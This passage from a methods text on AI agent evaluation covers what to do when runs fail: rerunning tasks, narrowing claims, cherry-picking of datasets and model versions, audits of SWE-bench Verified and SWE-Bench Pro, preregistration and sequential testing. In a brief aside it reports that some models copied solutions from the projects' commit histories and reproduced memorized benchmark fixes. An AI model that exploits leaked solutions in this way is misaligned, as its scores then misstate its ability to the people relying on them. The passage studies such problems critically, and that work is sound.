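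An evaluator who can't tell from the code whether a change matters can still run the same tasks both ways. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which METR ran five models on the same tasks with its own evaluation software, Vivaria, and with Inspect, which was replacing it. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR therefore could not have corrected for the move by changing every model's score by the same amount.

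A small comparison of old and new results may be too noisy to rely on. Suppose our evaluator reruns 40 of the completed tasks alongside the 40 missing ones. If one task in five changes its outcome between identical runs, the old and new scores on those 40 completed tasks could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance. Rerunning all 160 completed tasks would reduce this to about 7 points, but the evaluator would then have new results for every task and wouldn't need the old ones. After a substantial change to the setup, rerunning every task is usually better, although any defect shared by the old and new setups will remain.

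Evaluators cannot always repeat everything. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. To show progress since 2019, it combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. It called the result a "hybrid" trend and marked the three older models on the graph so that readers could see which measurements came from the earlier setup.

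## Narrowing the claim to what was completed

An evaluator who can't rerun the missing tasks, perhaps because the model is no longer available, can keep the existing results and claim less. The narrower claim needs a boundary, and there are three kinds.

A *feature boundary* selects tasks by something known before the run, such as their language or length. A *fault boundary* leaves out tasks that were unfair to every system, such as those with a broken test. The tasks that developers left out of SWE-bench Verified for equipment reasons fall in this group if the equipment would have failed for any model. An *outcome boundary* keeps only the tasks that finished. It takes the least effort, because evaluation software often drops failed runs from the denominator automatically, but it is the only one of the three that inflates the score even when the evaluator discloses it.

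### Why finished tasks make a poor boundary

Half of the 200 tasks in the earlier example are short and half are long. The agent solves 72 short tasks and 24 long ones. Suppose that 20 of the short tasks have broken tests that reject every answer, and that 40 of the long tasks time out because the agent is stuck and would never solve them.

| Boundary | Tasks counted | Solved | Score | Expected score on new tasks inside the boundary |
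|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 96 | 48% | 48% |
| Feature: short tasks | 100 | 72 | 72% | 72% |
| Fault: tasks with working tests | 180 | 96 | 53% | 53% |
| Outcome: tasks that finished | 160 | 96 | 60% | 60%, but nobody knows in advance which tasks these are |

Before running the agent on a new task, a user can see whether the task is short, in which case the 72% applies, and can check its test to find out whether the 53% applies. But nobody knows whether a new task will finish until the agent has tried it, so the best forecast is 80% × 60%, or 48%. The statement "The agent solves 60% of the tasks that finish" is true, and would probably be true of the next 200 tasks as well. It helps someone who already has an answer from the agent judge how far to trust it, but it predicts little about a task the agent has not tried.

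Suppose a second agent solves the same 96 tasks, but submits a wrong answer when it gets stuck instead of running out of time. All 200 of its runs finish, so it scores 48%. The two agents tie on short tasks and on tasks with working tests. On finished tasks, the first agent scores 60%, 12 points higher, only because that score leaves out its 40 timeouts. If the evaluator discloses the timeouts, a careful reader can work out the 48%, but the 60% is still a misleading measure of the agent.

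This can happen even if the finished tasks are no easier than the others. As in the earlier example of retries, suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each task, a 50% chance of crashing, and a 30% chance of finishing without solving it. It will score about 40% on the tasks that finish. Limiting the claim to finished tasks is harmless only if the other runs stopped for reasons unrelated to how the agent was doing.

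A fault boundary also raises the score, from 48% to 53% in this example, but it leaves the ranking unchanged if no system can pass the 20 broken tests, because removing them multiplies every score by 200/180. The ranking can change if some systems pass the broken tests.

### Choosing a boundary for its results

A claim about "short tasks" has a feature boundary, but the evaluator may have chosen that boundary because the agent did well on short tasks. As calculated earlier, an evaluator who can choose among five separate boundaries can find a false positive up to 23% of the time. Machine learning researchers face the same temptation when they test a method on many datasets and choose which to report. Several papers from 2018 showed how much difference this choice can make.

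The UCR archive is a public collection of datasets for testing methods that classify time series. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), by its maintainers Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, includes a spoof results section for a worthless method. The standard baseline gives each series the label of the most similar one in the training data. The spoof method did the same after deleting the first quarter of every series. On 20 chosen datasets, it beat the baseline every time, cutting the error rate by up to 6.8 percentage points. On all 85 datasets then in the archive, it won by at least one point on 19 and lost or drew on 66, and on one dataset its accuracy was 23 points lower.

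Every number in the spoof was true, and it stated that the test covered 20 datasets. Dau and colleagues point out that an outsider can almost never tell whether an author chose a subset before or after seeing the results. For several years, the archive's maintainers had asked users to promise informally to test on every dataset. Some users still tested on only a few, and the maintainers suspect that some of them avoided citing the archive so that nobody would notice. The maintainers don't object to every subset. They praise a paper that chose 17 datasets for their small size because its algorithm was slow, a reason unrelated to accuracy.

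Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, showed that selecting datasets can reverse a real result. They compared two common classification methods, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, on 66 datasets, and boosted trees did better on average. But on the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, logistic regression did better, with a p-value of about 0.0026.

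They also showed that requiring authors to report more datasets may not help. Suppose two methods are equally good and an author reports only the third of the datasets that most favours one of them. That method's average lead on the reported datasets will be about 1.1 standard deviations, whether there are 30 datasets in total or 300. But the lead needed for significance shrinks as the author reports more results, from 0.74 standard deviations with five datasets to 0.37 with 20. With enough datasets to choose from, an author can find a false improvement even while reporting nearly half of them.

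They propose that an inspector test both methods on a random sample of datasets and compare the results with the published ones. In the logistic regression example, an inspector who drew five of the 66 datasets at random detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials. Correcting the p-value instead would require knowing how many datasets the author chose from, which authors rarely state. It would also make real but modest improvements harder to detect.

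This kind of selection was common in a neighbouring field, research on software defences against attacks. These defences slow programs down, usually by an amount that researchers measure on a standard suite of programs. *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 50 papers on such defences. Among the papers to which the question applied, 4 of 9 from 2010 and 24 of 33 from 2015 left out part of a suite without proper justification. The rise could be chance, because there were so few papers from 2010. The omitted programs were often those likely to show a larger slowdown. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating and believe most of the problems were unintentional. They recommend running every program that can reasonably be run, explaining any omissions, and not presenting a partial average as comparable with a full one.

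In a later paper, *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested 13 forecasting methods and looked for the datasets that showed each one at its best. With four datasets chosen this way, 6 methods could appear to be the best, and 10 could appear to be in the top three. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. Going from three to six reduced the risk of identifying the wrong method as the best by about 40%, but 10 methods could still reach the top three.

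This is compatible with Komiyama and Maehara's finding that reporting more datasets can make false claims easier, because their pool of datasets grew along with the number reported. Roque and colleagues kept the pool fixed, so an author who reported more datasets had fewer left to hide. A reader of a narrowed claim should therefore ask what share of the results is missing, as well as how many are reported.

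### Leaderboards and model releases

Developers can also choose which version of a model to report. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best score. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

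Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect scores. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained 17 points by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Two comparisons are too few to estimate the average advantage of publishing only the higher score, and some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They recommend publishing every score permanently, including those of private versions.

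In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before a model's published lead was no longer statistically significant. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead was not statistically significant even assuming the developer had tested only one version.

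The top model's lead was significant, with a p-value of about 0.45%. The simplest correction multiplies this by the number of versions tested, so the result stays below 5% for up to 11 versions. This correction is too strict if the versions tend to make the same mistakes, because luck then has less effect on which one scores highest. In Yang and Chen's main scenarios, allowing for this raised the limit to between 13 and 17 versions, but in one scenario the limit fell to eight when they also allowed for uncertainty in the other estimates. Nobody outside the company knows how many versions it tested. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for this number, and for a record of how they fixed the list of versions before seeing any scores.

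Entire benchmarks can also be missing from a model's published results. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reviewed 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. It found that 35% reported no multilingual benchmark, and that a table of every model against every multilingual benchmark was 93% empty. Only four releases reported multilingual safety tests. Readers usually can't tell whether a developer never ran a missing benchmark or ran it and disliked the score. Reporting only English results is reasonable, but only if the developer limits the claim to English.

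### How SWE-bench became SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, the set of real software bugs that SWE-bench Verified was drawn from, shows what a fault boundary can achieve. An agent receives a project's code and a bug description, and hidden tests check its repair. Some tests required details missing from the description. One checked for the exact wording of a warning, which the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

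OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI removed a problem if any reviewer found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3%. It kept 500 of the remaining 540 or so, including as many of the hardest as possible.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the reduced one. The remaining problems were easier on average, but scores also rose among problems of similar estimated difficulty, which is good evidence that the review removed unfair problems and not just hard ones.

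However, many of the removed problems were probably solvable. If they had all been impossible, GPT-4o's score would have risen from 16% to about 50%, because the same successes would have been divided among less than a third of the problems. The two published scores imply that it solved roughly 8% of the removed problems. This is only an estimate, partly because OpenAI also introduced a more reliable testing setup, but it fits the company's view that the filter was probably overzealous. OpenAI accepted this to be more confident in the problems that remained.

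The review also changed what the benchmark measured. Removing vague descriptions made the scoring fairer, but real bug reports are often vague. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that the 500 problems come from only twelve Python projects. They also found that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the problems in under an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. A high score therefore supports a claim about small, clearly described repairs in popular Python projects much more strongly than a claim about software engineering in general.

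### Looking for faults only among the failures

Some faulty problems remained. Brand and Denain found 85 problems that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved. They examined 40 of these, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) later reported serious faults in a higher share of problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

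The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which were drawn from o3's failures. Unfair tests make a model more likely to fail, so this sample was bound to contain a high concentration of them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

Those other problems probably contain a different kind of fault. A model can pass a test that is too lenient with an incomplete repair, so problems with such tests are more likely to be among those the model solved. An evaluator who looks for faults only among the failures will miss them, and removing only the faulty problems found there will make the score too high.

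Suppose a model solves 250 of 500 tasks, but overly strict tests caused 50 of the failures and overly lenient tests caused 50 of the successes. Removing all 100 faulty tasks leaves 200 successes out of 400, so the score stays at 50%. Removing only the 50 faulty failures raises it to 250/450, or 56%. An evaluator who checks only the failures for faults would get this higher score. Every task removed would be faulty, but the faulty tasks the model passed would still count.

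OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark score rather than just removing the 82 problems, partly because it had found signs that models had been trained on the benchmark's problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the description for some problems. Removing faulty tests would not fix this, because models can also memorize problems whose tests are fair.

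Later scores show that the faulty tests affected some systems more than others. The top model on Vals AI's list scored 97.0%, which means it failed about 15 of the 500 problems and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously faulty. Either those faults were less of an obstacle than the reviewers thought, or the model knew things that the descriptions left out. Removing the 82 problems could therefore change the ranking.

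OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of that benchmark that applied an automated filter to the whole dataset, not just to one model's failures. Of the 731 tasks, a review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 as broken, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. This time the faults included tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Tasks that the filter did not flag did not get a full review, so more of them may be broken.

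The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. A model with this score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count, even if it solved every sound one. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

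### When a smaller claim is worth more

Narrowing can still be the best choice. In the running example, all 100 short tasks returned a result, so the agent's 72% score on them is complete, with a confidence interval of about 63% to 81%. A team that wants to use the agent for short tasks can act on this narrower claim. But unless the evaluator knows why the 40 long runs stopped, they can't tell from the worst-case bounds whether the agent solves even half of all 200 tasks.

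The evaluator in this case chose the short tasks because their results were complete. This is a better reason than a high score, but completeness and high scores can be related, because an agent tends to finish the tasks it does well on. The 72% doesn't show how well the agent would do on the long tasks, so a team that needs it for those has learned little from the narrower claim.

Narrowing also works better for showing that a system can do something than for showing that it can't. If an agent completes a certain kind of cyberattack in a test, that result stands even if half the other runs crashed. If it fails every attack in the runs that finished, the evaluator cannot conclude that it is unable to carry out the others. OpenAI removed unfair problems from SWE-bench partly because it used the benchmark to assess how autonomous its models were becoming, and faulty tests made them look less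 capable than they were.

### Subsets that preserve rankings

An evaluator who only needs to compare systems may be able to leave out most of the tasks. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) looks for small sets of datasets that rank models in nearly the same order as a full benchmark. It selects datasets by features measured beforehand, without using the scores of the models being ranked.

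One of their methods, called farthest-first, starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen, so that the subset covers as much variety as possible. On a benchmark of 112 time-series datasets and 35 classification methods, their best approach needed only five datasets to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order. By contrast, Roque and colleagues could make nearly half of their forecasting methods look best by picking only four datasets based on the results.

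Even with a correlation of 0.95, a method in a ranking of 35 typically shifts by about three places, so a subset this small can separate strong methods from weak ones but may not identify the best. On 57 language tasks, farthest-first selection preserved the overall order better than random selection but did worse on mean reciprocal rank, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking.

The approach also needs features that predict which models will do well. For recommender systems, the available features helped little, and random selection preserved the order at least as well. Even where the method worked, Gusev and Zaytsev found that reliable results needed more datasets. On the time-series benchmark, the typical successful approach needed five datasets on average to reach a correlation of 0.90, but 11 by a more cautious standard.

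The evaluator does not choose which tasks finish in a partial failure, so there is no reason to expect the completed subset to have this property. An evaluator who can rerun only a few tasks could use the same idea to pick the missing tasks that differ most from the completed ones. This might improve a ranking, but it would not show whether an agent solves more than half of the target set, because a subset can rank systems correctly while making all their scores too high or too low.

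## Declaring the narrower boundary before running again

In the running example, the agent solved 72 of the 100 short tasks. An evaluator who narrows the claim to short tasks after seeing this result has fitted the claim to it, so the result can't count against the claim. If the evaluator writes down the narrower boundary and then runs the agent again, the new results can count against the claim, because the agent may do worse than before.

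As calculated earlier, an evaluator who tests only the best-looking of five categories can announce a false success up to 23% of the time. If the evaluator instead declares that category and gives the agent new tasks from it, the rate is at most 5%, because the luck that made the category look good doesn't carry over to the new tasks.

### Repeating a striking result

In *Scientific Utopia*, Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012) describe doing this with one of their own findings. Motyl and Nosek had asked 1,979 people from the political left, right and centre to match the shade of grey in which a word appeared. Moderates were more accurate than extremists on either side (p = 0.01), which suggested that extremists literally see the world in black and white. Motyl and Nosek had already chosen which journals to submit to.

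But they had not planned the analysis in advance, and the study was easy to run again online, so they repeated it with 1,300 people while preparing the paper. The effect disappeared (p = 0.59), and they did not publish the finding. They write that their lab mates knew about the repeat, which removed any temptation to ignore it. A public declaration also makes a disappointing result hard to hide, because other people know about the rerun.

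The repeat was probably less decisive than it sounds. Nosek and colleagues gave it a 99.5% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But a p-value of 0.01 from 1,979 people would normally imply only about a 55% chance with 1,300 people, unless the second sample had a more informative mix of moderates and extremists. Still, if the first estimate were right, a p-value of 0.59 or higher would occur only about 6% of the time. That is good evidence against the effect, though Nosek and colleagues do not call it definitive.

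Gelman and Loken suggest making this standard wherever new data are easy to gather. Researchers would run half as many original experiments and follow each with a preregistered repeat, recording its methods and analysis beforehand. Gelman and Loken don't think preregistration would suit most of their own research, because it uses public data on elections and opinion that they already know well, and their best hypotheses came from looking at the data. Preregistration is usually easier for AI evaluators because they can run the agent again, although writing new tasks may take a lot of work.

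### What to write down

A declaration has to settle the choices the evaluator could otherwise make after seeing the new results. Two templates for research with language models list many of these choices. Vaccaro wants researchers to record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the token and time limits, the number of retries, and how they will handle malformed or refused answers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) covers studies in which a model labels data, and adds a rule for abandoning a model if too many of its outputs are invalid.

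For the running example, suppose a team wants to use the agent for short tasks, but only if it solves more than 60% of them. The evaluator could write this declaration:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent solves more than 60% of short tasks. |
| Boundary | A task is short if the reference model used fewer than 50,000 tokens on it. |
| Reason | All 40 missing runs were on long tasks, and the team needs the agent only for short ones. |
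| Already seen | 160 scores from the first run: 72 of 100 short tasks solved, and 24 of 60 long tasks. Scores by subject were also examined. |
| New data | 100 new short tasks from the same source, one run each. First-run results do not count. |
| Setup | Same model version, prompts, harness, tools, scorer and one-hour limit as the first run. |
| Denominator | 100. Timeouts, refusals and unreadable answers count as failures. |
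| Retries | Up to three after a host error, with identical settings. None after any other outcome. A task with no result after three retries counts as a failure. |
| Abandonment | If host errors leave more than 10 tasks without a result, there is no verdict. This is checked before anyone sees the scores. |
| Analysis | One test at the 5% level. The claim passes with 69 or more successes. |
| Result against the claim | With 68 or fewer successes, the claim is dropped. With 51 or fewer, the report states that the agent probably solves less than 60%. No other boundary is tested on these data. |
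| Time stamp | 7 December 2026, 09:00 UTC, on a public registry, before the first new run. |

The boundary has to use something the evaluator knows before the agent starts, which rules out "tasks that finish". "Short tasks" is too vague, because the evaluator could decide afterwards that a failed task was fairly long. Thomas and colleagues' standard for choosing models is useful for tasks too. Under that standard, an outsider reading the plan should be able to tell whether any new model qualifies. Here, an outsider could check whether a new task qualifies by running the reference model on it and counting the tokens the model uses.

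The first run serves as a pilot. Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. She thinks trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know that the final prompt may have been chosen because it produced the expected pattern. After a partial failure, the evaluator should likewise list the boundaries they considered and rejected and the scores they saw.

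Keeping the original bar of "more than half" would have made the second run a weak test, because the first run had almost settled that question. An agent that solved only half of such tasks would get 72 or more out of 100 less than once in 100,000 tries. The agent has a more realistic chance of missing the 60% bar. If its true rate on short tasks is 72%, it has about a 78% chance of reaching the required 69 successes. That chance falls to about 30% if the true rate is 66%, and to 4% if it is exactly 60%.

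Using new tasks matters too. Running the same 100 tasks again would show whether the agent had been lucky in its attempts, but if those tasks were unusually easy, they would still be easy the second time. If no new tasks are available, the evaluator can rerun the old ones and limit the claim to those 100.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) required a benchmark to have at least 1,000 test questions before they would draw a firm conclusion from it. Autocast, a set of forecasting questions, narrowly missed with 977. They kept the rule and labelled Autocast exploratory before running any model on it, so they would draw no firm conclusion from its results.

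### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

A time stamp proves when someone wrote a plan, but not whether they had already run the evaluation. Recruiting people for an experiment leaves traces, whereas anyone can query a released language model privately, find the prompt that gives the desired answer, and then preregister that prompt. To get around this, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers settle the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

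They tried this on two tasks in which any apparent effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The rate should be zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. Researchers could choose among eleven combinations of prompts and settings to get the answer they wanted. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

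Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the procedure in March 2026. The first eligible model was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed on this one.

The results support testing on something new, but they don't clearly show why it works. On the diary task, a false effect meant that a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do that about 31% of the time, so a success due only to chance would fail to recur about 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. Some of the false effects may therefore have been chance rather than prompts that worked on only one model. Thomas and colleagues chose a low threshold on purpose, to catch shifts of about three points, and also report other thresholds.

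After a partial failure, waiting for the next model usually doesn't help, because the evaluator wants to know about the current one. New tasks serve the same purpose as a new model if nobody has run the agent on them. Waiting for a new model is better suited to a claim about a method, for example, that a certain harness improves coding agents in general.

### Faults that a new run repeats

Xu and Chen's work began with a result from an automatic search, which had been trying out changes to the harness around a small language model tuned on ageing research. The search started from a setup that gave the model very few tokens in which to think and answer. It found that results improved with a "rescue", which asked the model again with thinking turned off if it had used nearly all its tokens. The improvement held up on a second set of questions.

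Later audits explained the result differently. In a corrected re-evaluation, the starting setup produced no readable answers to any of 556 questions, so almost any change that got the model to answer would have looked like progress. Turning thinking off from the beginning, which the search had never tried, did about as well with less than half the tokens. The software had also been sending the model the correct answer to each question as an earlier turn in the conversation. Repeating the test could not expose this leak because every call in the repeat contained it too.

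Xu and Chen then ran four preregistered studies. In the first two, they compared a setup that limited thinking and answer together to 512 tokens with one that had thinking turned off. They divided the difference in score into three parts:

> gain = correct answers on questions that only the new setup answered readably + change on questions that both answered readably − correct answers on questions that only the old setup answered readably

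Each part is a share of all the questions. For SmolLM3-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the parts were 19.7, −3.6 and −5.3 points, for a total gain of 10.8. The new setup was slightly worse on the questions that both setups could answer, and it scored higher overall only because it left fewer answers unreadable. Newly readable answers accounted for most of the gain in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

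If an evaluator reruns an incomplete evaluation with a longer time limit and the score rises from 48% to 56%, the agent may have given better answers, or it may only have finished more often. To separate the two, the evaluator can declare before the rerun that the report will show how often the agent finished and how often its finished answers were correct.

Xu and Chen tested how often a repeat reproduces an error by putting six known defects into their evaluation, one at a time, and measuring the effect of each on two separate samples. They counted a distortion as reproduced if it was clearly larger than 5 points in both samples, went in the same direction, and clearly differed in size by less than 5 points. This happened in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess. In one of the nine, a defect changed the reference answers to about a fifth of the questions and lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 9.7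 points in the first sample and 9.0 in the second, so the repeat would have seemed to confirm a wrong score.

The 9 out of 20 figure does not estimate how often repeats miss faults in general, because all six defects came from one project and the design of the experiment largely determined the size of the distortion in seven of the nine cases. Of the other 11 cases, seven were inconclusive. The other two of the nine are more informative, and they are enough to show that a declared boundary and fresh data do not protect against a fault that both runs share. An evaluator has to look for such faults directly. Xu and Chen found the leaked answers partly by comparing the number of tokens in each prompt with the number it should have contained, and this check raised no false alarms in their later tests.

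### When the plan has to change

The second run can go wrong in ways the declaration didn't cover. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that a deviation can lower or raise the severity of a test (how likely it was to expose a false claim) and can make the conclusion more valid, so it is not always a problem. He discusses unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, wrong assumptions, and supporting hypotheses that the data contradict.

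Suppose ten of the 100 new short tasks have broken tests that reject every answer. An agent that solves 72% of sound tasks would average about 65 successes and have a 19% chance of reaching the required 69. If the evaluator drops the ten tasks and requires 63 successes out of 90, that agent's chance of passing rises to about 70%, while an agent that solves exactly 60% of sound tasks still passes only about 3% of the time. This deviation makes the test more valid and keeps it severe, as long as the evaluator checks all 100 tasks for faults, not only those the agent failed.

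Now suppose all the tests work, the agent solves 66 tasks, and the evaluator adds another 100 because the result was so close to passing. If the evaluator would do this after any failure, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%, which makes the test less severe. Adaptive clinical trials allow extensions like this, but they set the rules and a stricter threshold beforehand.

Deviations from a study's plan are common, and researchers often don't mention them. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a standard table for reporting them in psychology. Each row gives the plan's original wording, what the researchers did instead, their reason, and how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. It also records when the deviation happened, from before data collection to after the results were known, because a change made after seeing the results is more likely to introduce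 bias. A separate part covers decisions the plan left open. Where possible, researchers should report the planned analysis next to the changed one.

Disclosing a deviation seems to do little harm to a paper's reception. Willroth and Atherton contacted 170 journal editors and reported results from 34. On average, these editors said that a deviation that was reported and explained would leave their opinion of a paper unchanged or slightly better, but that they would think much worse of the paper if a reviewer discovered an unreported one. The editors who answered may care about preregistration more than most.

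Planning for the problem in advance is better still. On 8 October 2026, in the middle of Xu and Chen's second study, their account ran out of money and the hosting platform shut down their machine. They moved to another with the same type of processor. Following a rule already in their plan, they repeated 900 calls for each of three models and found the outputs identical, token for token. They discarded the interrupted evaluation and reran it from the beginning, which avoided mixing results from before and after the failure.

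Their fourth study had a much stricter rule about deviations, and because of it they lost all their formal conclusions. The study tested whether a search neglects the less common answer when most of its practice questions have the same answer. Xu and Chen had promised in the plan to log a digital fingerprint of every prompt before the replication stage began. Instead, they saved each evaluation's fingerprints on their machine just before making its calls. They disclosed this at the time but did not classify it as a deviation.

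After they had read the results, Codex, an AI coding agent, reviewed the study and pointed out that this was a deviation under their own rules, and that any recorded deviation made every claim in the study descriptive only. They accepted this, recorded the deviation as D001 and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers in the report stayed the same, but 5 of the 12 claims, which had met their criteria, now carried no verdict.

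Xu and Chen had no evidence that the missing log affected any result, so the penalty looks out of proportion. But the rule did prevent them from deciding, after seeing the results, that the deviation was too small to matter. An evaluator could keep most of that protection, with fewer disproportionate penalties, by listing in the declaration which deviations would cancel the claim, such as changing the boundary or the pass mark after seeing a score, and which would only need reporting, such as a late log file.

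### Does allowing deviations defeat the purpose?

In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, Mark Rubin (2025) argues that a plan its author is willing to change provides no better guarantee than no plan. He extends the problem of forking paths to planned studies. Suppose a researcher plans to compare two groups with Student's t-test, which assumes the groups have equal variance, and switches to Welch's version when the data violate this assumption. Other samples would have led to other changes. Nobody can list all the possible changes, so nobody can count the tests the procedure contains or calculate its false positive rate.

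The objection applies even if the researcher follows the plan exactly, because they would have deviated if the data had been different. Forbidding all deviations would fix the error rate, but would sometimes force the researcher to use a test they know is wrong for the data. Rubin also cites evidence that about three quarters of preregistered studies across five fields contained at least one deviation.

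Lakens had already suggested that other researchers can judge a deviation by checking whether defensible alternative analyses lead to the same conclusion. Rubin responds that this check covers only the data at hand and ignores the changes that other samples would have required.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose definition of severity both of them use, has argued that error rates should refer to the experiment the researcher actually ran. On that view, the Student's test that the researcher abandoned would no longer count. Rubin replies that repeating the experiment actually run would also produce surprises and call for further changes.

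In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo (2026) explains why some choices made after seeing the data are harmless, though she does not answer Rubin directly. If the police search a whole database for a DNA match, they use the same data to pick the suspect and to support the case against them. The match is still convincing if false matches are extremely rare. Mayo cares about whether the method separated real effects from spurious ones well in this case, not only how often it would go wrong in the long run.

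Her argument explains why the first run is enough to claim that the agent solves more than half of short tasks, but not that it solves more than 60%. If the agent solved only half of them, 72 successes out of 100 would be so unlikely that the evaluator could have picked the best of a hundred boundaries and still been confident in "more than half". For "more than 60%", the p-value is about 0.8%. If the evaluator picked the best of ten separate boundaries, luck alone would produce a p-value that low about 8% of the time, so this claim needs the new run.

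Rubin is right that nobody can calculate an exact error rate for a procedure with open-ended deviations, but the rate may still be close to 5%. Student's and Welch's tests usually agree, and the choice between them depends on how much the groups vary, not on which result the researcher wants. The deviations to worry about are the ones researchers make because of a disappointing score.

Rubin accepts that preregistration is useful when testers are confident that nothing will force them to change the procedure, as in industrial quality control. A repeated evaluation is closer to that situation than most psychology experiments are, because the first run has already revealed many of the ways the second could fail, and the evaluator can write a rule for each. If something unexpected still forces a deviation, the evaluator can report the result with and without it. If the two results agree, the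 unknown error rate matters little. If the claim passes only with the deviation, the evaluator should call it exploratory and test it on new tasks.

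## Testing again without raising the error rate

The declaration in the example above sets aside all 160 scores from the first run. An evaluator who expects some runs to fail can use the scores from both runs by planning for this before the first one. Some statistical methods keep the false positive rate at 5% even when a claim is tested more than once or narrowed between runs. Clinical trials have long used them, and several papers from 2026 apply similar methods to language models.

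### Planned looks at the results

Testing a claim on half the data and again on all of it, at 5% each time, gives an overall false positive rate of 8.3%. A *group-sequential test* keeps the overall rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each planned look at the data. In the version that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, the threshold is the same at every look. It is about p = 0.029 for two equally spaced looks, 0.016 for five and 0.011 for ten. The two thresholds of 0.029 add up to 5.8%, but the combined false positive rate is 5% because the looks share data.

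The drawback is that a final p-value of 0.04 is no longer significant, although it would have been with a single look. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design is much stricter at the early look than at the final one. With two looks, the thresholds are about 0.005 at halfway and 0.048 at the end. This suits an evaluator who expects to finish the target set and would stop early only for an overwhelming result.

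A partial failure rarely leaves exactly half the results, so the evaluator can't work out the thresholds beforehand. *Alpha spending* solves this by setting in advance how much of alpha, the false positive rate the evaluator is willing to accept, may be used by the time a given share of the data is in. The simplest plan uses alpha in proportion to the data. If alpha is 5% and 160 of 200 tasks are complete, the evaluator may use 80% of it, or 4%.

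To claim that the agent solves more than half of similar tasks, the evaluator needs at least 92 successes in the first test of 160 tasks. A threshold of 91 would give a false positive rate of 4.8%, which is too high for the first test, while 92 gives about 3.5%. That leaves about 1.5% for the second test, on all 200 tasks. A threshold of 113 there would add 1.6%, which is slightly too much, so the threshold is 114. Both thresholds are one success higher than for a single test, and they lower the overall false positive rate from the 6.0% calculated earlier to about 4.4%. If only 120 tasks had returned results, the first test could have used 3% and would have required 71 successes.

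The timing of the looks must not depend on the scores. It does no harm if a server crash changes when the evaluator looks, but adding another look because the score is just below the threshold breaks the plan.

### Intervals that allow any stopping point

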